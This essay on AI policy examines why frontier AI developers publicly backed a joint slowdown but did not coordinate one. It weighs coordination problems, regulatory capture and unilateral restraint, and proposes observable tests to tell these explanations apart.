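By December, everyone knew that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said they preferred joint restraint to an unrestrained race. A year earlier, a company head might have worried that suggesting a slowdown would look weak or foolish, but that worry should now be much smaller. Developers still lacked common knowledge of four things they would need to act.

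The AI leaders had not agreed on what would trigger a slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it. Musk, Altman and Hassabis could all endorse the word without agreeing on what evidence should make them slow down, or when.

The AI leaders had not agreed on a limit either. Amodei wanted a waiting period for each new model, while Altman and Brockman wanted a ceiling on capability. A developer could follow either rule while breaking the other. There was also disagreement about what to measure. Four days after the OpenAI proposal, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit.

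There was also no proof of compliance. Evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI had not asked any of its four evaluator groups to check how fast it was developing AI. The accord's auditors will examine safety controls and report to each company's board, so rivals will get no assurance about how fast the others are developing AI.

Finally, nobody knew what China would do. In September, Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude there. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he rejected cooperation despite the progress at the summit. So Chinese leaders had little reason to expect American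 restraint, whatever American executives said. Amodei's plan complicates matters further by asking China to cooperate while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips.

The statements may have changed what developers believed even though no joint slowdown followed. In the example with developers A and B, A should slow down at the higher level of danger only if it is at least 56% sure that B will too. A statement that raised A's confidence from 30% to 50% would be a considerable success, but A still wouldn't slow down.

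### Three explanations for the lack of a joint slowdown

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the companies as sincere but stuck, and calls their position a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Axios uses the same label. But if assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

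The companies have a financial reason not to slow down. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Martin notes that AI shares fell after the statements of 12 September. But investors may be more tolerant than this suggests. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its speed limit. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that 14 days would cost the company almost nothing.

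Sacks suspects that the companies want regulation that favours them. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that not doing so would show they wanted "regulatory capture". The companies did have something to fear from Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit that froze the current ranking would therefore favour Anthropic.

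The details of Amodei's plan count against this explanation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want companies to escape liability by complying with federal rules. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But large developers can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones can, so the rules might favour them even if nobody intended that.

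The least flattering explanation is that the companies could slow down alone and choose not to. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example on safety, and that this encourages others to race too. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay show that companies can manage short unilateral slowdowns.

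In Gan's model, most of the risk remains when only one developer keeps to a safe pace, and that developer would probably lose the race. The explanation that AI leaders are sincere but stuck therefore seems the most plausible one for a slowdown lasting a year or more. It is much less convincing for delays of a few weeks, which the companies have shown they can manage.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

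More statements of concern would not help, because a company would make them under any of the three explanations. These observations would be more useful:

| What to look for | Sincere but stuck | Seeking favourable regulation | Able to slow down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge to wait 60 days if named rivals do too, with inspectors | Makes it and keeps it | Prefers a law that it helps to write | Avoids it, or sets conditions nobody can meet |
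| Response when a rival verifiably delays a training run | Delays one too | Waits for legislation | Carries on and takes the lead |
| Position on a strict law that exempts small developers | Supports it | Tries to extend it to newcomers or weaken it | Supports the idea but resists early dates |
| Internal estimates of what a longer delay would cost | Large losses to rivals | Losses outweighed by weaker competition | Losses the company could easily bear |

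The pledge would be the most revealing, because a company would not have to act on it unless its rivals joined. Antitrust law gives the companies some excuse for not making one, but they could ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific text. If they refused to do even that, it would be hard to believe that they want to slow down but can't do it alone.

The explanation may also differ between companies. A developer that has fallen behind could support a slowdown because it hopes to catch up, while the leading developer supports it out of fear.

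Anthropic's six-week delay is an early test of whether one developer's restraint can lead another to hold back. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind put off a comparable training run before January and let evaluators confirm it, that would be the first sign that it can. If a rival used the six weeks to get ahead, Anthropic would have good reason not to delay a run again.
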